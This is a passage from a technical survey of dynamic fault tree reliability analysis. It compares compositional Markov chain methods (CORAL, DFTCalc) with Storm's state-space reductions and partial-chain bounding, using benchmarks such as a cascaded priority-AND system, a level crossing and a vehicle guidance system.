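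*Modular Criticality Analysis for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2024) addresses the same question for trees that analysts solve through their state spaces, and reports experiments in which analysing modules separately limited the growth in states. In *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving and Model Checking*, Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues (2017) object that modular solution doesn't provide a verified, reduced list of the shortest sequences of failures that lead to system failure.

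### Dependencies that cross the tree

One can also avoid large dynamic modules by restricting what the tree may express. Basgöze and colleagues mention SD fault trees, which allow dynamic behaviour only inside the basic events. Efficient methods based on cut sets or simplified models exist for these trees, but the trees can't describe everything a dynamic fault tree can.

Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory keeps the upper tree static but allows dependencies between distant branches. Suppose a plant has two cooling lines and loses its cooling if both fail. Each line fails if its pump or its valve fails. The pumps share a load, so when one fails, the other works harder and is more likely to fail. This dependency connects the two branches, so neither line is a module, and the modular method would put all four components into one Markov chain.

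Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, would model only the two pumps dynamically. They call such a set of mutually dependent events a dependency group. A small Markov chain or Petri net gives the probability of each combination of states in the group, and a binary decision diagram for the whole tree then uses these joint probabilities. Say that both pumps have failed with probability 0.03, only the first with 0.07, only the second with 0.07, and neither with 0.83. Each valve has failed with probability 0.05, independently of everything else. The plant loses its cooling with probability

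0.03 + 2 × 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.83 × 0.05² = 0.0391.

Each pump taken alone has a failure probability of 0.1. Treating the pumps as independent would give 0.0210, little more than half the correct value.

Tolo and Andrews extend this to dependencies between whole subtrees. They solve each subtree at a series of times, build a failure-time distribution from the results, and use it in a small model of the dependency. For a subtree on cold standby, for example, this preserves timing information that a single probability would lose. If two fault trees share components, Tolo and Andrews fix the states of those components to make the trees independent, then combine the results for all possible states.

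This helps only while the dependency groups stay small. Ten dependent events need 1,024 joint probabilities, and the model that produces them can itself suffer from state-space explosion. Tolo and Andrews demonstrate the extension on a symbolic example and give no run times, so it is unclear how it would compare with Storm-dft on large trees.

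## The cascaded priority system and the parallel processor: building the chain piece by piece

Modular solution works best with static gates near the top of the tree, and the cascaded priority-AND system has none there. This benchmark has twelve components in three groups of four, called A, C and D, and each group fails when all four of its components have failed. One priority-AND gate has C on the left and D on the right. The top gate is also a priority-AND gate, with A on the left and this gate's output on the right. Each group is a module, but all three lie below a dynamic gate, so Galileo converts the whole tree to one Markov chain. That chain has 4,113 states, slightly more than the 4,096 possible sets of failures among twelve components.

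The system fails only if D is the last group to fail. Every component has a failure rate of 1 per unit of time, so all twelve have failed by time 1 with probability (1 − e⁻¹)¹² = 0.00407. Each group is equally likely to be the last, so the unreliability is a third of this, 0.001357. Few trees are symmetrical enough for this shortcut, but here it gives a value for checking a program's output.

Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga, in *A Compositional Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2007), instead build the chain by compositional aggregation. They give every component and gate its own tiny chain, join these chains one at a time, and shrink the result after each join. Hermanns and Katoen had already used this method on a telephone system in 2000, and Crouzen's master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Compositional Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees using IOIMCs* (2006), applied a compositional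 approach to dynamic fault trees.

### Markov chains that exchange signals

Two ordinary Markov chains can run side by side, but neither can affect the other. In a fault tree, a component's failure has to reach the gate above it, and a spare gate has to switch on its spare. Boudali and colleagues therefore use input/output interactive Markov chains (I/O-IMCs), which have four kinds of transition:

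- A timed transition happens after an exponentially distributed delay, as in an ordinary chain.
- An output signal, written with an exclamation mark, as in fail!, happens immediately.
- An input signal, written with a question mark, happens only when another chain sends the matching output. The chain can wait for it indefinitely.
- An internal step happens immediately, like an output, but no other chain can react to it.

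If a state has both an output signal and a timed transition, the output always goes first, because it happens immediately and an exponential delay has zero probability of ending the moment it starts. In the fault tree, this means a failure passes up through all the gates it affects before any other component fails.

Every state must also accept every input signal. If a signal has no effect, the chain stays in the same state. Without this rule, a gate that couldn't accept a signal could prevent a component from failing.

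A cold spare has four states. It starts in *dormant*, and the input activate? takes it to *active*. A timed transition with rate λ then leads to *failing*, and the output fail! leads to *failed*. A warm spare has one more transition, from *dormant* to *failing*, with rate dλ. A component that is in use from the start needs only the states *working*, *failing* and *failed*.

An AND gate with inputs A and B has five states. A's failure signal moves the gate from *initial* to *A failed*, and B's moves it from *initial* to *B failed*. The other input's signal then moves it to *failing*, where the gate sends its own fail! signal and moves to *failed*. A priority-AND gate with A on the left is almost the same, but if B's signal comes first, the gate moves to *cannot fail* and stays there.

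A functional dependency has no chain of its own, but each dependent component gets a small extra chain that sends the component's failure signal as soon as the component or one of its triggers fails. Spare gates need more signals than other gates because a gate that claims a shared spare has to activate it and signal to the other gates that it is no longer available.

### Joining, hiding and merging

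Once each element of the tree has its chain, the program repeats three steps until one chain is left:

1. Join two chains. A state of the joint chain is a pair of states, one from each. Matching outputs and inputs happen together, and everything else happens independently.
2. Hide every signal that no remaining chain needs, which turns it into an internal step.
3. Merge equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if they allow the same visible signals, apart from internal steps on the way, and lead at the same total rates to each other class of equivalent states.

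The timed transitions of the two chains need no coordination. As Arnold and colleagues point out, this is because exponential delays are memoryless.

As an example, we can join a priority-AND gate, with A on the left and B on the right, to component A, which has failure rate α. A has three states and the gate has five, so there are fifteen pairs of states, but only eight can occur. For instance, the gate can't be in *A failed* while A is working.

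| Component A | Gate | What can happen next | State after merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| working | initial | A fails at rate α, or B's signal arrives | Start |
| failing | initial | A's signal reaches the gate, or B's signal arrives | A's signal pending |
| failed | A failed | B's signal arrives | Waiting for B |
| failed | failing | the gate sends its failure signal | Gate failing |
| failed | failed | no visible signal | End |
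| working | cannot fail | no visible signal | End |
| failing | cannot fail | no visible signal | End |
| failed | cannot fail | no visible signal | End |

No other chain uses A's signal, so the program hides it. Four of the eight states then become equivalent, because the gate will never send another signal from any of them, and merging them leaves five states. In one of the four, A is still working and may fail later, but that failure only leads to another state in the same class, and Boudali and colleagues ignore timed transitions within a class.

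The program keeps "A's signal pending" separate from "Waiting for B", even though an internal step leads from one to the other. It does so because a signal from B at the same instant could still reach the gate first and rule out the gate's failure.

In the next round, the program joins this chain to component B, which has failure rate β, and hides B's signal. The joint chain has seven reachable states. B's time to failure is exponentially distributed, so the probability that B fails at the same instant as A is zero, and the pending state can now merge with its successor, leaving four states. From the start, A's failure leads at rate α to a state where only B is working, and B's failure then leads at rate β to the failure of the gate. If B fails first, at rate β, the chain goes directly to its final state.

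### Why the order of joining matters

The program can join the chains in any order and get an equivalent result. This works because, as Boudali and colleagues prove, replacing a chain with an equivalent smaller one doesn't change the behaviour of any larger chain that contains it. But the size of the intermediate chains depends heavily on the order.

In the cascaded system, a good order for building the chain starts with the groups. Joining four components to their AND gate gives a chain that tracks only the number of failures. It has six states: zero, one, two or three failures, the gate about to send its signal, and the final state. The program can reuse this chain for all three groups by renaming the signals.

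C, D and their priority-AND gate then reduce to 22 states. Twenty of these combine zero to four failures in C with zero to three in D, and the other two are the gate's signal state and the end state. Combining these 22 states with the six states of group A gives at most 6 × 22 = 132 combinations, and the top gate adds only a few more.

The final chain is smaller still. For the system to fail, all eight components of A and C have to fail before the last component of D does, and it doesn't matter whether A or C fails completely first. So the chain only has to track the number of failures among those eight (zero to eight) and among D's four (zero to three). That gives 9 × 4 = 36 states, plus one for system failure and one in which the system can no longer fail, for a total of 38.

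A bad order would join all twelve components before adding any gate. Every component's signal would then have to stay visible, so the program couldn't hide any signals or merge any states. Even without the states that can't occur because outputs go first, the joint chain would have 28,672 states, seven times as many as Galileo's. The final chain would have the same 38 states, but the program might run out of memory before reaching it. Merging could also be slow, because the algorithm takes up to the order of n³ steps for n states.

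These savings also depend on the components being identical. If all twelve had different failure rates, the program would have to track exactly which ones had failed. The final chain would combine 2⁸ = 256 sets of failures in A and C with the fifteen sets in D that leave at least one component working. With the two end states, that makes 3,842 states, only slightly fewer than the 4,113 that Galileo needs.

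### CORAL against Galileo

Boudali and colleagues implemented the method in a program, CORAL, and tested it on the cascaded system and a version of the parallel processor that Dugan and colleagues had analysed in 1992. This computer has sixteen processors in four groups, each with three active processors and a cold spare. A group fails when two of its three active positions have no working processor, and the computer fails when any group fails. Four network elements each connect one processor from every group, so losing a network element disables four processors at once. These shared connections prevent any group from being a module, so Galileo again has to build a single chain.

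The table gives each program's total run time and the largest chain it had to store. Katoen and Stoelinga reprint the results from Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga (2010), *A Rigorous, Compositional, and Extensible Framework for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*.

| System | Program | States | Transitions | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascaded priority-AND | Galileo | 4,113 | 24,608 | 490 s |
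| | CORAL | 133 | 465 | 67 s |
| Parallel processor | Galileo | 32,757 | 426,826 | 13,111 s |
| | CORAL | 1,325 | 13,642 | 65 s |
| Cardiac assist system | Galileo | 8 | 10 | 1 s |
| | CORAL | 36 | 119 | 94 s |

The 2007 paper has almost the same sizes, with 132 states instead of 133 for the cascaded system. Both programs computed an unreliability of 0.00135668 for that system at time 1, which agrees with the calculation by hand. (The reprint labels the cardiac rows as a second cascaded system. Their unreliability of 0.6579 shows what they are, since it is the cardiac device's value at 10,000 hours.)

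On the parallel processor, CORAL finished in about a minute, while Galileo took more than three and a half hours. But CORAL's run time doesn't include the work of finding a good order for combining the parts of the tree. Users had to supply that order themselves, and Boudali and colleagues chose theirs by judging which parts interacted most.

On the cardiac system Galileo was far better, because it could solve the three units separately and never stored more than eight states. The multiprocessor system, a fourth case in the 2007 paper, fell in between, with 157 states for CORAL and 253 for Galileo. Boudali and colleagues conclude that their method suits trees with symmetries, or with many elements and few connections between them. Galileo's method seems better for trees with few basic events, even if these are closely connected. They call for more research on when to use each method, and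 four systems are too few to settle the question.

CORAL could also analyse larger parallel processors on which Galileo ran out of memory:

| Processors per group | CORAL's largest chain | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1,325 states | 65 s |
| 5 | 43,105 states | 309 s |
| 6 | 1,180,565 states | 1,989 s |

Each extra processor per group makes the largest chain about thirty times larger. Compositional aggregation therefore postpones the state-space explosion but doesn't prevent it. If this growth continued, the largest chain would have more than thirty million states with seven processors per group.

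### DFTCalc

DFTCalc, the successor to CORAL, chooses the order itself. For each possible join it calculates a score based on the number of outgoing transitions in the joint chain, and it uses these scores to decide what to join next. Arnold and colleagues assembled the program largely from existing tools:

1. A translator reads the fault tree in Galileo's text format. It describes each element in LNT, a language for processes that communicate, and writes a separate file that specifies which signals connect the elements.
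2. CADP, a toolbox for systems of communicating processes, turns the descriptions into chains, joins them, hides signals and merges states.
3. One of two model checkers, MRMC or IMCA, computes the unreliability from the final chain. IMCA can also compute the mean time to failure.

To add a new kind of gate, a developer describes its states and signals in LNT and adds the description to DFTCalc's library. The other elements don't need to change, because they interact with the new gate only through signals. In a program that builds the whole chain at once, a new gate may require changes to the code that generates every state. Katoen and Stoelinga mention that researchers have used this flexibility to add cyber attacks and maintenance strategies to fault trees.

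The signals also allow more general trees. Earlier programs accepted only basic events as spares or as dependents of a trigger. CORAL was the first to accept entire subsystems in either role, so a computer with its own power supply can serve as a spare. However, neither program can always produce an ordinary Markov chain. When several failures coincide, the tree may not specify what happens next, and the unreliability is then an interval.

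Arnold and colleagues compared DFTCalc with CORAL on five models and found that DFTCalc was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as fast. On the parallel processor with four processors per group, DFTCalc took 235 seconds and CORAL took 491. DFTCalc's final chain was also smaller, with 72 states instead of 142.

These times are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. CORAL had taken only 65 seconds for a parallel processor with the same structure and unreliability. Arnold and colleagues count every step from translation to analysis, which may explain part of the difference. They also infer that DFTCalc is faster than Galileo. This is very likely true for the parallel processor, but DFTCalc took 51 seconds for the cardiac system, which Galileo had solved in one second. The final chain for that system had only 16 states, so most of the 51 seconds probably went into running the tools rather than into calculation.

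Another weakness is that DFTCalc builds the chain for each element without regard to the rest of the tree. Spel's *Smart Semantics for Fault Trees* (2015) gives the example of an AND gate over two components that are in use from the start. DFTCalc's standard descriptions still allow each component to be dormant, to fail while dormant and to receive an activation signal. This produces a chain of fourteen states, although five are enough, or four if the components have the same failure rate. Spel proposes checking the tree first and leaving out the dormant behaviour wherever no spare gate can require it. In trees without repairs, it can also be left out for the primary component of a spare gate, which is active from the start.

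Spel still describes the number of states as the bottleneck in analysing fault trees. Katoen and Stoelinga report that Storm, which builds the chain for the whole tree but simplifies it along the way, is often much faster than the compositional method. *The Dynamic Fault Tree Rare Event Simulator*, by Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga, presents a program that instead uses simulation to estimate the unreliability of systems that fail very rarely.

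According to the University of Twente's *What is DFTCalc?*, anyone may use DFTCalc under the permissive, open-source MIT License, and a web version runs in the browser. CADP, which DFTCalc uses to build its chains, is free only for academic use.

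## The example computer and the railway crossing: removing states that do not matter

Unlike DFTCalc, the program that Volk and colleagues built on Storm creates one chain for the whole tree, but it avoids many states that differ only in ways that can't affect the result. Two of their benchmarks show how it does this.

One is NASA's hypothetical example computer system, from the agency's fault tree handbook. Junges (2015), in *Simplifying Dynamic Fault Trees by Graph Rewriting*, describes it as a computer with 14 components in four subsystems:

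- Two processors share a spare, and one working processor is enough.
- Three of the five memory slots have to work. One interface connects slots 1 to 3 and another connects slots 3 to 5, so slot 3 can use either.
- There are two buses, of which one is enough.
- The operator interface consists of hardware and software.

The other example is a Dutch railway level crossing from Guck, Katoen and colleagues' *Smart Railroad Maintenance Engineering with Stochastic Model Checking* (2014). The crossing fails if its controller, its barrier or at least two of its four sensors fail. A disconnected cable disables all four sensors. The barrier has a motor, a cold spare motor and a switch that changes between them. It fails if both motors fail, or if the switch fails before the first motor does. This fault tree is a simplified illustration. The trees that Guck and colleagues took from Movares, a Dutch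 engineering consultancy, contain only static gates.

### Don't-care states

The program marks each node of the tree as *operational*, *failed*, *fail-safe* or *don't-care*. An operational node works but may still fail. A fail-safe node has not failed and no longer can. A don't-care node can no longer affect the top event.

Once the program has marked the gates that have failed or become fail-safe, it works down the tree from the top. If all the gates above a node have failed, are fail-safe or no longer matter, the program marks the node as don't-care, overwriting its previous status. States that differed only in that status then become identical.

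Suppose the crossing's main motor fails while the switch still works. The priority-AND gate over the switch and the motor is now fail-safe, because the motor failed first. The switch has no other gate above it, so it becomes don't-care, and the program creates no new state for its later failure.

The savings are larger when a whole subsystem can be ignored. Suppose a system has two of NASA's computers and needs only one to keep running. Once one has failed, nothing that happens to its 14 components matters. Without pruning, the program would keep recording their failures and combining each record with every state of the other computer.

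### Counting identical parts

For n identical components, often only the number of failures matters, which reduces the 2ⁿ combinations of working and failed components to n + 1 states. The four sensors have 16 such combinations, but only five states if the program just counts failures. Merging states also changes the rates. If each sensor fails at rate μ, the count goes from zero to one at rate 4μ and from one to two at rate 3μ.

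Symmetry reduction extends this idea to identical subtrees. If two such subtrees are in the same state and a component fails in the right-hand one, the program records the failure in the left-hand one instead. With s possible states per subtree, this reduces s² combinations to s(s + 1)/2. The saving is at most a factor of two for a pair, but it grows quickly with the number of copies. In a working crossing with ten sets of four sensors, each set has at most one failed sensor and therefore five possible states, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Recording only whether each set has a failure leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and recording only how many sets have one leaves 11.

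According to Katoen and Stoelinga, the subtrees must connect to the rest of the tree only through a single static gate. Several things can therefore break the symmetry:

- The parts may have different failure rates.
- They may have different connections. In NASA's computer, memory slots 1 and 2 are interchangeable, but slot 3 isn't interchangeable with either, because it has a second interface.
- The gate above them may depend on order. Exchanging the inputs of a priority-AND gate can turn a failure into a harmless sequence.
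- The analyst may want to know about one particular component, so the program has to keep track of which one failed.

In the crossing, the cable gives each sensor a second connection to the rest of the tree. But a cable failure always makes the crossing fail, so an analyst can remove the functional dependency and put the cable directly under the top OR gate. The sensors then meet the condition.

### One order for triggered failures

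When a trigger disables several components, the program processes their failures one after another, although no time passes between them. In one variant of NASA's example, several computers have power supplies that all depend on the grid. With ten computers, a grid failure can disable the supplies in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 combinations of working and failed supplies. If the order has no effect on the outcome, the program can follow a single order, which passes through 11 combinations.

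This is partial-order reduction. Before building the chain, the program analyses the tree to find which triggered failures it can process in any order. It has to keep the different orders if, for example, two disabled components compete for the same spare.

The program can then remove the intermediate states as well. Volk and colleagues also allow triggers that cause a failure only with some probability. If a trigger with rate λ disables a component with probability 0.8, the program replaces the intermediate state with two direct transitions, one at rate 0.8λ to the state where the component has failed and one at rate 0.2λ to the state where it still works. If no unresolved choices remain, the result is an ordinary Markov chain, which is much faster to analyse.

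### Merging the eight-state example

The chain for the tree with components A, B and C had eight states. Recording statuses instead of failure histories reduces the number to six. If B fails first, the priority-AND gate becomes fail-safe and A becomes don't-care, so the program never creates state BA. States AC and CA have the same statuses, so they become one state.

The program still distinguishes A, C and the state in which both have failed. C's only gate is the spare gate, which remains operational after A fails, so C doesn't become don't-care. But if A or C fails first, the system fails exactly when B does, whatever happens to the remaining component. Bisimulation minimisation, the merging step that DFTCalc applies after every join, detects this and leaves four states:

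| Merged state | Original states | Next transition | Probability at 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Start | to "needs B" at rate α + dγ, or to "needs C" at rate β | 0.779 |
| Needs B | A, C, AC, CA | to F at rate β | 0.126 |
| Needs C | B, BA | to F at rate γ | 0.084 |
| F | F | | 0.011 |

After the first failure, only one further failure matters. If β and γ are equal, as in the numerical example, even the states "needs B" and "needs C" merge.

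Bisimulation finds equivalences that the simpler rules miss, but it works on states that the program has already built. Pruning and symmetry reduction save the work of building them. The crossing shows what each step contributes:

| Reductions applied | Sensor possibilities while working | Barrier possibilities while working | Total states, including failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 4 | 21 |
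| Don't-care pruning | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Pruning and symmetry | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Pruning, symmetry and bisimulation | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The last step assumes that both motors have the same failure rate when active. The barrier then fails at that rate whether it has lost its switch or its main motor.

### Which results stay correct

A reduction can discard information that a different question would need. Volk and colleagues list which measures remain valid:

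| Measure | Separate modules | Don't-care pruning | Symmetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliability at a given time | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability that the system ever fails | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean and variance of the time to failure | no | yes | yes |
| Expected number of component failures before system failure | no | no | yes |
| Probability that a given component has failed when the system fails | no | no | limited |
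| Probability that a given component causes the system failure | no | yes | limited |

The three-component tree shows why pruning gives the wrong number of component failures. With the rates used earlier, an average of 2.43 components have failed by the time the system does, including the last failure. The four-state chain always reaches F after two transitions, so counting transitions would give exactly 2. The missing failures do not affect when the system fails, but a maintenance planner may still have to pay for them.

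"Limited" means that the program can use only a weaker form of symmetry reduction, because the measure refers to a particular component. Similar restrictions can apply to conditional measures, such as the mean time to failure given that a certain component has failed.

### Rewriting the tree before conversion

One can also simplify the tree before creating any states. Junges, Guck and colleagues point out in *Fault Trees on a Diet* (2015) that engineers usually draw trees to follow the structure of the system, and that programs generate others from design models. Both kinds tend to contain redundant gates.

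Their program searches the tree for known patterns and replaces each with an equivalent one. Katoen and Stoelinga count 29 rules, while Junges and colleagues describe 28 families of rules. The simplest rule combines an OR gate with another OR gate directly below it. The same works for AND gates. Two priority-AND gates can be combined only if the lower gate is the first input of the upper one, because otherwise the combined gate would require an order that the original gates did not.

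Some rules remove gates that can never fail. Suppose an AND gate has two priority-AND gates as inputs, one requiring B to fail before C and the other requiring C to fail before B. If B and C can't fail at the same instant, the AND gate can never fail. Before applying the rule, the program must check that B and C can't fail together, since a common trigger could disable both at once. It must also check that removing the connections doesn't prevent a spare from being activated.

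Occasionally the program has to enlarge a tree before it can shrink it. A priority-AND gate with inputs B, C and B again would require B to fail both before and after C. To detect that this is impossible, the program splits the gate into two priority-AND gates, rearranges them into the conflicting pair above, and then removes them. Trying every sequence of rules would take too long, so the program applies them in a fixed order of priority, first removing disconnected parts, then removing redundant gates, and finally rearranging what is left.

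Junges proved that every rule preserves unreliability and the mean time to failure. The proof doesn't cover the other measures in the table.

Junges and colleagues tested rewriting on 183 trees from seven families, using DFTCalc as the solver with limits of two hours and 8,000 megabytes of memory. DFTCalc solved 125 of the original trees and 174 of the rewritten ones. For level crossings, the number solved rose from 15 to 31 out of 36. On the trees that DFTCalc could solve either way, rewriting reduced the total time from 41.3 hours to 18.4 hours. The rewriting usually took 7 to 12 seconds.

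In a few cases, rewriting the tree led to a larger chain or higher memory use. Junges and colleagues attribute this mainly to DFTCalc's automatic choice of which chains to join first, which can be worse for the rewritten tree.

### Storm against DFTCalc

Volk and colleagues compared their program with DFTCalc on 164 trees that had already been rewritten, so any gains were in addition to those from rewriting. Each run was limited to one hour and 8 gigabytes of memory. Besides the example computer and the crossing, the trees covered the cardiac assist system, a section of a chemical plant, and the multiprocessor and sensor-filter families. In the multiprocessor family, each computing module has a processor, memory and two disks, and neighbouring modules share spare memory. A program generated the sensor-filter trees from a design model.

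The table gives the number of trees solved and, in brackets, the total time for those trees.

| Family | Trees | Unreliability, DFTCalc | Unreliability, Storm | Mean time to failure, DFTCalc | Mean time to failure, Storm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example computer | 42 | 38 (28,000 s) | 42 (3.1 s) | 36 (26,000 s) | 40 (7,000 s) |
| Multiprocessor | 42 | 40 (21,000 s) | 42 (21 s) | 38 (19,000 s) | 38 (2,100 s) |
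| Level crossing | 38 | 29 (27,000 s) | 38 (2.1 s) | 29 (27,000 s) | 38 (65 s) |
| Sensor-filter | 30 | 26 (16,000 s) | 30 (1.8 s) | 25 (14,000 s) | 29 (4,400 s) |
| Cardiac assist | 8 | 8 (1,300 s) | 8 (0.36 s) | 8 (1,300 s) | 8 (0.36 s) |
| Chemical plant | 4 | 4 (360 s) | 4 (0.30 s) | 4 (320 s) | 4 (0.16 s) |

For unreliability, Storm solved all 164 trees in about 29 seconds, while DFTCalc solved 145 in 26 hours. The mean time to failure is a better test of the new reductions, because Storm couldn't solve modules separately for it. Storm's advantage there was much smaller but still large, as it solved 157 trees in under four hours while DFTCalc solved 140 in about 24 hours.

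Part of the difference is also unrelated to the method, since the two programs are built on different software, as Katoen and Stoelinga acknowledge. The benchmarks have weaknesses too. Junges doubts that the priority-AND gates in the sensor-filter trees express what their designers intended.

Volk and colleagues also tried the reductions separately on one tree from each of the four large families. Times are in seconds, and all columns except the last are for unreliability.

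| Tree | No reduction | Symmetry only | Don't-care pruning only | Modules only | All three | Mean time to failure, symmetry and pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example computer | 30.3 | 15.6 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Multiprocessor | 337.8 | 46.0 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Level crossing | 53.6 | 0.1 | 53.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sensor-filter | 22.1 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

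On the multiprocessor, all the reductions together cut the time from 337.8 seconds to 0.05, but solving the modules separately achieves this on its own. Solving modules separately does not help with the mean time to failure, which took 334.0 seconds to compute without reductions and 0.21 with symmetry and pruning.

Pruning removes almost no states from the level crossing model. The crossing fails as soon as any subsystem fails, so it never keeps working with a failed subsystem that the analysis could ignore. Its many identical parts make it well suited to symmetry reduction. Pruning removes much more from the multiprocessor trees, because the systems they model can keep working after losing whole computers.

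Storm's intermediate chains were often ten times smaller than DFTCalc's. But on some of the example-computer and multiprocessor trees, symmetry reduction missed too many equivalent states, and DFTCalc needed less memory.

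## The vehicle guidance system: bounding the answer from part of the chain

Even with pruning and symmetry reduction, the largest vehicle guidance tree has a chain of more than five million states, which took about 34 minutes to build. Ghadhab and colleagues instead had the program build only part of the chain and use it to calculate a lower and an upper bound that are certain to enclose the exact unreliability. Allowing a relative error of one per cent, they needed 206,410 states, or 4 per cent of the chain, and the calculation took 12 seconds.

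### The designs

The system steers an automated car. One function block builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras, radar and other sensors, a second plans a path, and a third controls the brakes, powertrain and other actuators. Because the driver may not be ready to take over, the system has to keep working for a while after a component fails. Ghadhab and colleagues compare three safety concepts:

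- Triple redundancy: three copies of the guidance function run in parallel, and a voter rejects any single wrong result.
- Nominal and safety path: a full-featured path runs alongside a simpler one built to stricter safety requirements. If the nominal path fails, the car follows the safety path with reduced functions.
- Main and fallback path: the main path detects its own hardware faults, and a switch then activates a fallback path that was on cold standby.

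Each concept can run on different hardware, with one to eight driver-assistance computers. The fault trees have three layers: the tasks of the whole system, the function blocks that perform them, and the hardware. Functional dependencies link each computer to the blocks that run on it, so a program can generate the tree for a new hardware layout in milliseconds. Of the other dynamic gates, a priority-AND gate models a switch that breaks before it is needed, and a spare gate models the fallback path. A sequence enforcer models faults that matter only after the safety mechanism that normally catches them has failed.

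Transient faults add no states to the chain, because the system either fails at once or returns to its previous state.

The table shows seven of the eight designs. The number of elements includes gates and basic events.

| Safety concept | Computers | Elements in the tree | States | Unreliability at 10,000 hours | Mean time to failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triple redundancy | 3 | 233 | 5,377 | 0.016 | 86,000 hours |
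| Nominal and safety path | 1 | 185 | 193 | 0.060 | 69,000 hours |
| Nominal and safety path | 2, one with extra fault detection | 168 | 1,153 | 0.012 | 110,000 hours |
| Nominal and safety path | 3 | 211 | 5,953 | 0.010 | 340,000 hours |
| Nominal and safety path | 5 | 266 | 109,369 | 0.017 | 280,000 hours |
| Nominal and safety path | 8 | 305 | 5,179,105 | 0.017 | 270,000 hours |
| Main and fallback path | 2 | 170 | 385 | 0.010 | 310,000 hours |

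Running both paths on one computer defeats the purpose of having two paths, and the unreliability is six times that of the same concept on three computers. The designs with five and eight computers have higher unreliability than the one with three, at least partly because they need seven working actuators instead of four. Each actuator has a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so each extra one needed adds about 0.001 to the unreliability.

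The best designs average about 10⁻⁶ failures per hour over 10,000 hours, a hundred times the limit of 10⁻⁸ that Ghadhab and colleagues give for the strictest safety level. But they chose the failure rates for illustration, and the results are not those of an actual BMW system.

Ghadhab and colleagues also calculated measures for a car that has lost some of its functions but still drives safely. With the nominal and safety path on three computers, the probability of failing within 10,000 hours without losing functions first is 0.010. The probability of losing functions and then failing within the next hour is 0.00000004. Some of these measures require the probability of first entering each degraded state, and the largest chain has more than half a million such states. They calculated all these probabilities in one pass by working forwards from the start state.

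### A pessimistic and an optimistic chain

The program can build a partial chain by stopping after a fixed number of component failures. Katoen and Stoelinga took this idea from ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, under which engineers ignore high-order failures. However, Ghadhab and colleagues point out that the standard requires analysts to look beyond double failures when a design relies on redundant safety mechanisms.

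At the edge of the partial chain are states that the program has found but not explored. It knows which components have failed in them, but not which further failures would bring the system down. For the mean time to failure, it completes the chain in two ways:

- In the pessimistic chain, the next component failure always brings the system down. The rate of this transition is the sum of the failure rates of all the components that still work. The real system cannot fail sooner, so this chain gives a lower bound.
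- In the optimistic chain, the system survives until every remaining component has failed. The program calculates how long that takes on average and adds a transition whose rate is one divided by this time. This gives an upper bound.

For two remaining components with rates a and b, the average time until both have failed is 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b). The corresponding formula for n components with different rates has 2ⁿ − 1 terms.

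### Two pairs of units

A system has two pairs of identical running units, and each of the four units has a failure rate of 0.001 per hour. The system fails as soon as both units of either pair have failed. The first failure occurs after 250 hours on average. The four possible states with one failed unit are equivalent, so the program can treat them as a single state.

If exploration stops at depth one, three units are still working. In the pessimistic chain, the next failure occurs after another 333 hours on average and causes the system to fail, so the lower bound is 583 hours. In the optimistic chain, the system fails only when all three units have failed, which takes another 333 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,833 hours on average, so the upper bound is 2,083 hours.

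These bounds are wide but may already be enough. If the requirement is a mean time to failure of at least 500 hours, the lower bound proves that the design meets it. If the requirement is 2,500 hours, the upper bound proves that it doesn't. A requirement of 1,000 hours falls between the bounds, so the program has to continue.

It therefore explores the state with one failure. With probability 1/3, the next unit to fail belongs to the damaged pair, and the system fails. Otherwise, each pair has one unit left. The pessimistic chain gives this new state another 500 hours and the optimistic chain 1,500 hours. The bounds become

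250 + 333 + 2/3 × 500 = 917 hours and 250 + 333 + 2/3 × 1,500 = 1,583 hours.

The lower bound is now exact, because with one unit left in each pair, any further failure brings the system down. The program can't confirm this until it explores that state too.

| Explored states | Mean time to failure: lower bound | Mean time to failure: upper bound | Unreliability at 100 hours: lower bound | Unreliability at 100 hours: upper bound |
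| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start only | 583 hours | 2,083 hours | 0 | 0.330 |
| Start and one failure | 917 hours | 1,583 hours | 0.0159 | 0.0477 |
| All | 917 hours | 917 hours | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |

The bounds on unreliability need different chains. The optimistic chain above has the correct average lifetime for a system that fails only after all three remaining failures, but the wrong distribution. The probability that all three units fail within 100 hours is 0.0009. A single exponential delay with a mean of 1,833 hours gives a probability of 0.053, which is far too high for a lower bound on unreliability.

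Ghadhab and colleagues use a simpler construction. For the upper bound on unreliability, they count every unexplored state as a system failure. For the lower bound, they assume that a system entering such a state never fails. The gap between the bounds equals the probability of entering an unexplored state by the end of the mission. After the first step in the example, the gap is 0.330, the probability that at least one unit fails within 100 hours.

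### Which states to explore next

If the bounds are too far apart, the program explores more states and recalculates the bounds. Katoen and Stoelinga describe a heuristic for choosing these states when the measure is the mean time to failure. The program starts with the states that the system is likely to reach and whose own bounds are far apart.

The gap between the bounds for the whole system is the sum of the gaps at the unexplored states, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that state. A state with a probability of 0.9 and a gap of 10 hours contributes 9 hours, while one with a probability of 0.01 and a gap of 5,000 hours contributes 50. Exploring the second state can therefore narrow the bounds more, even though the system rarely reaches it.

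This method can follow a likely sequence of failures much further than an unlikely one, and it continues until the result is accurate enough. The early programs cut off every sequence after the same number of failures.

### Why the upper bound takes most of the time

Katoen and Stoelinga report experiments on the four large families of trees from the comparison with DFTCalc. The program stopped when the gap between the bounds on the mean time to failure fell below 10 per cent of their average. Some trees whose full chains had not fitted into memory now took only minutes to analyse.

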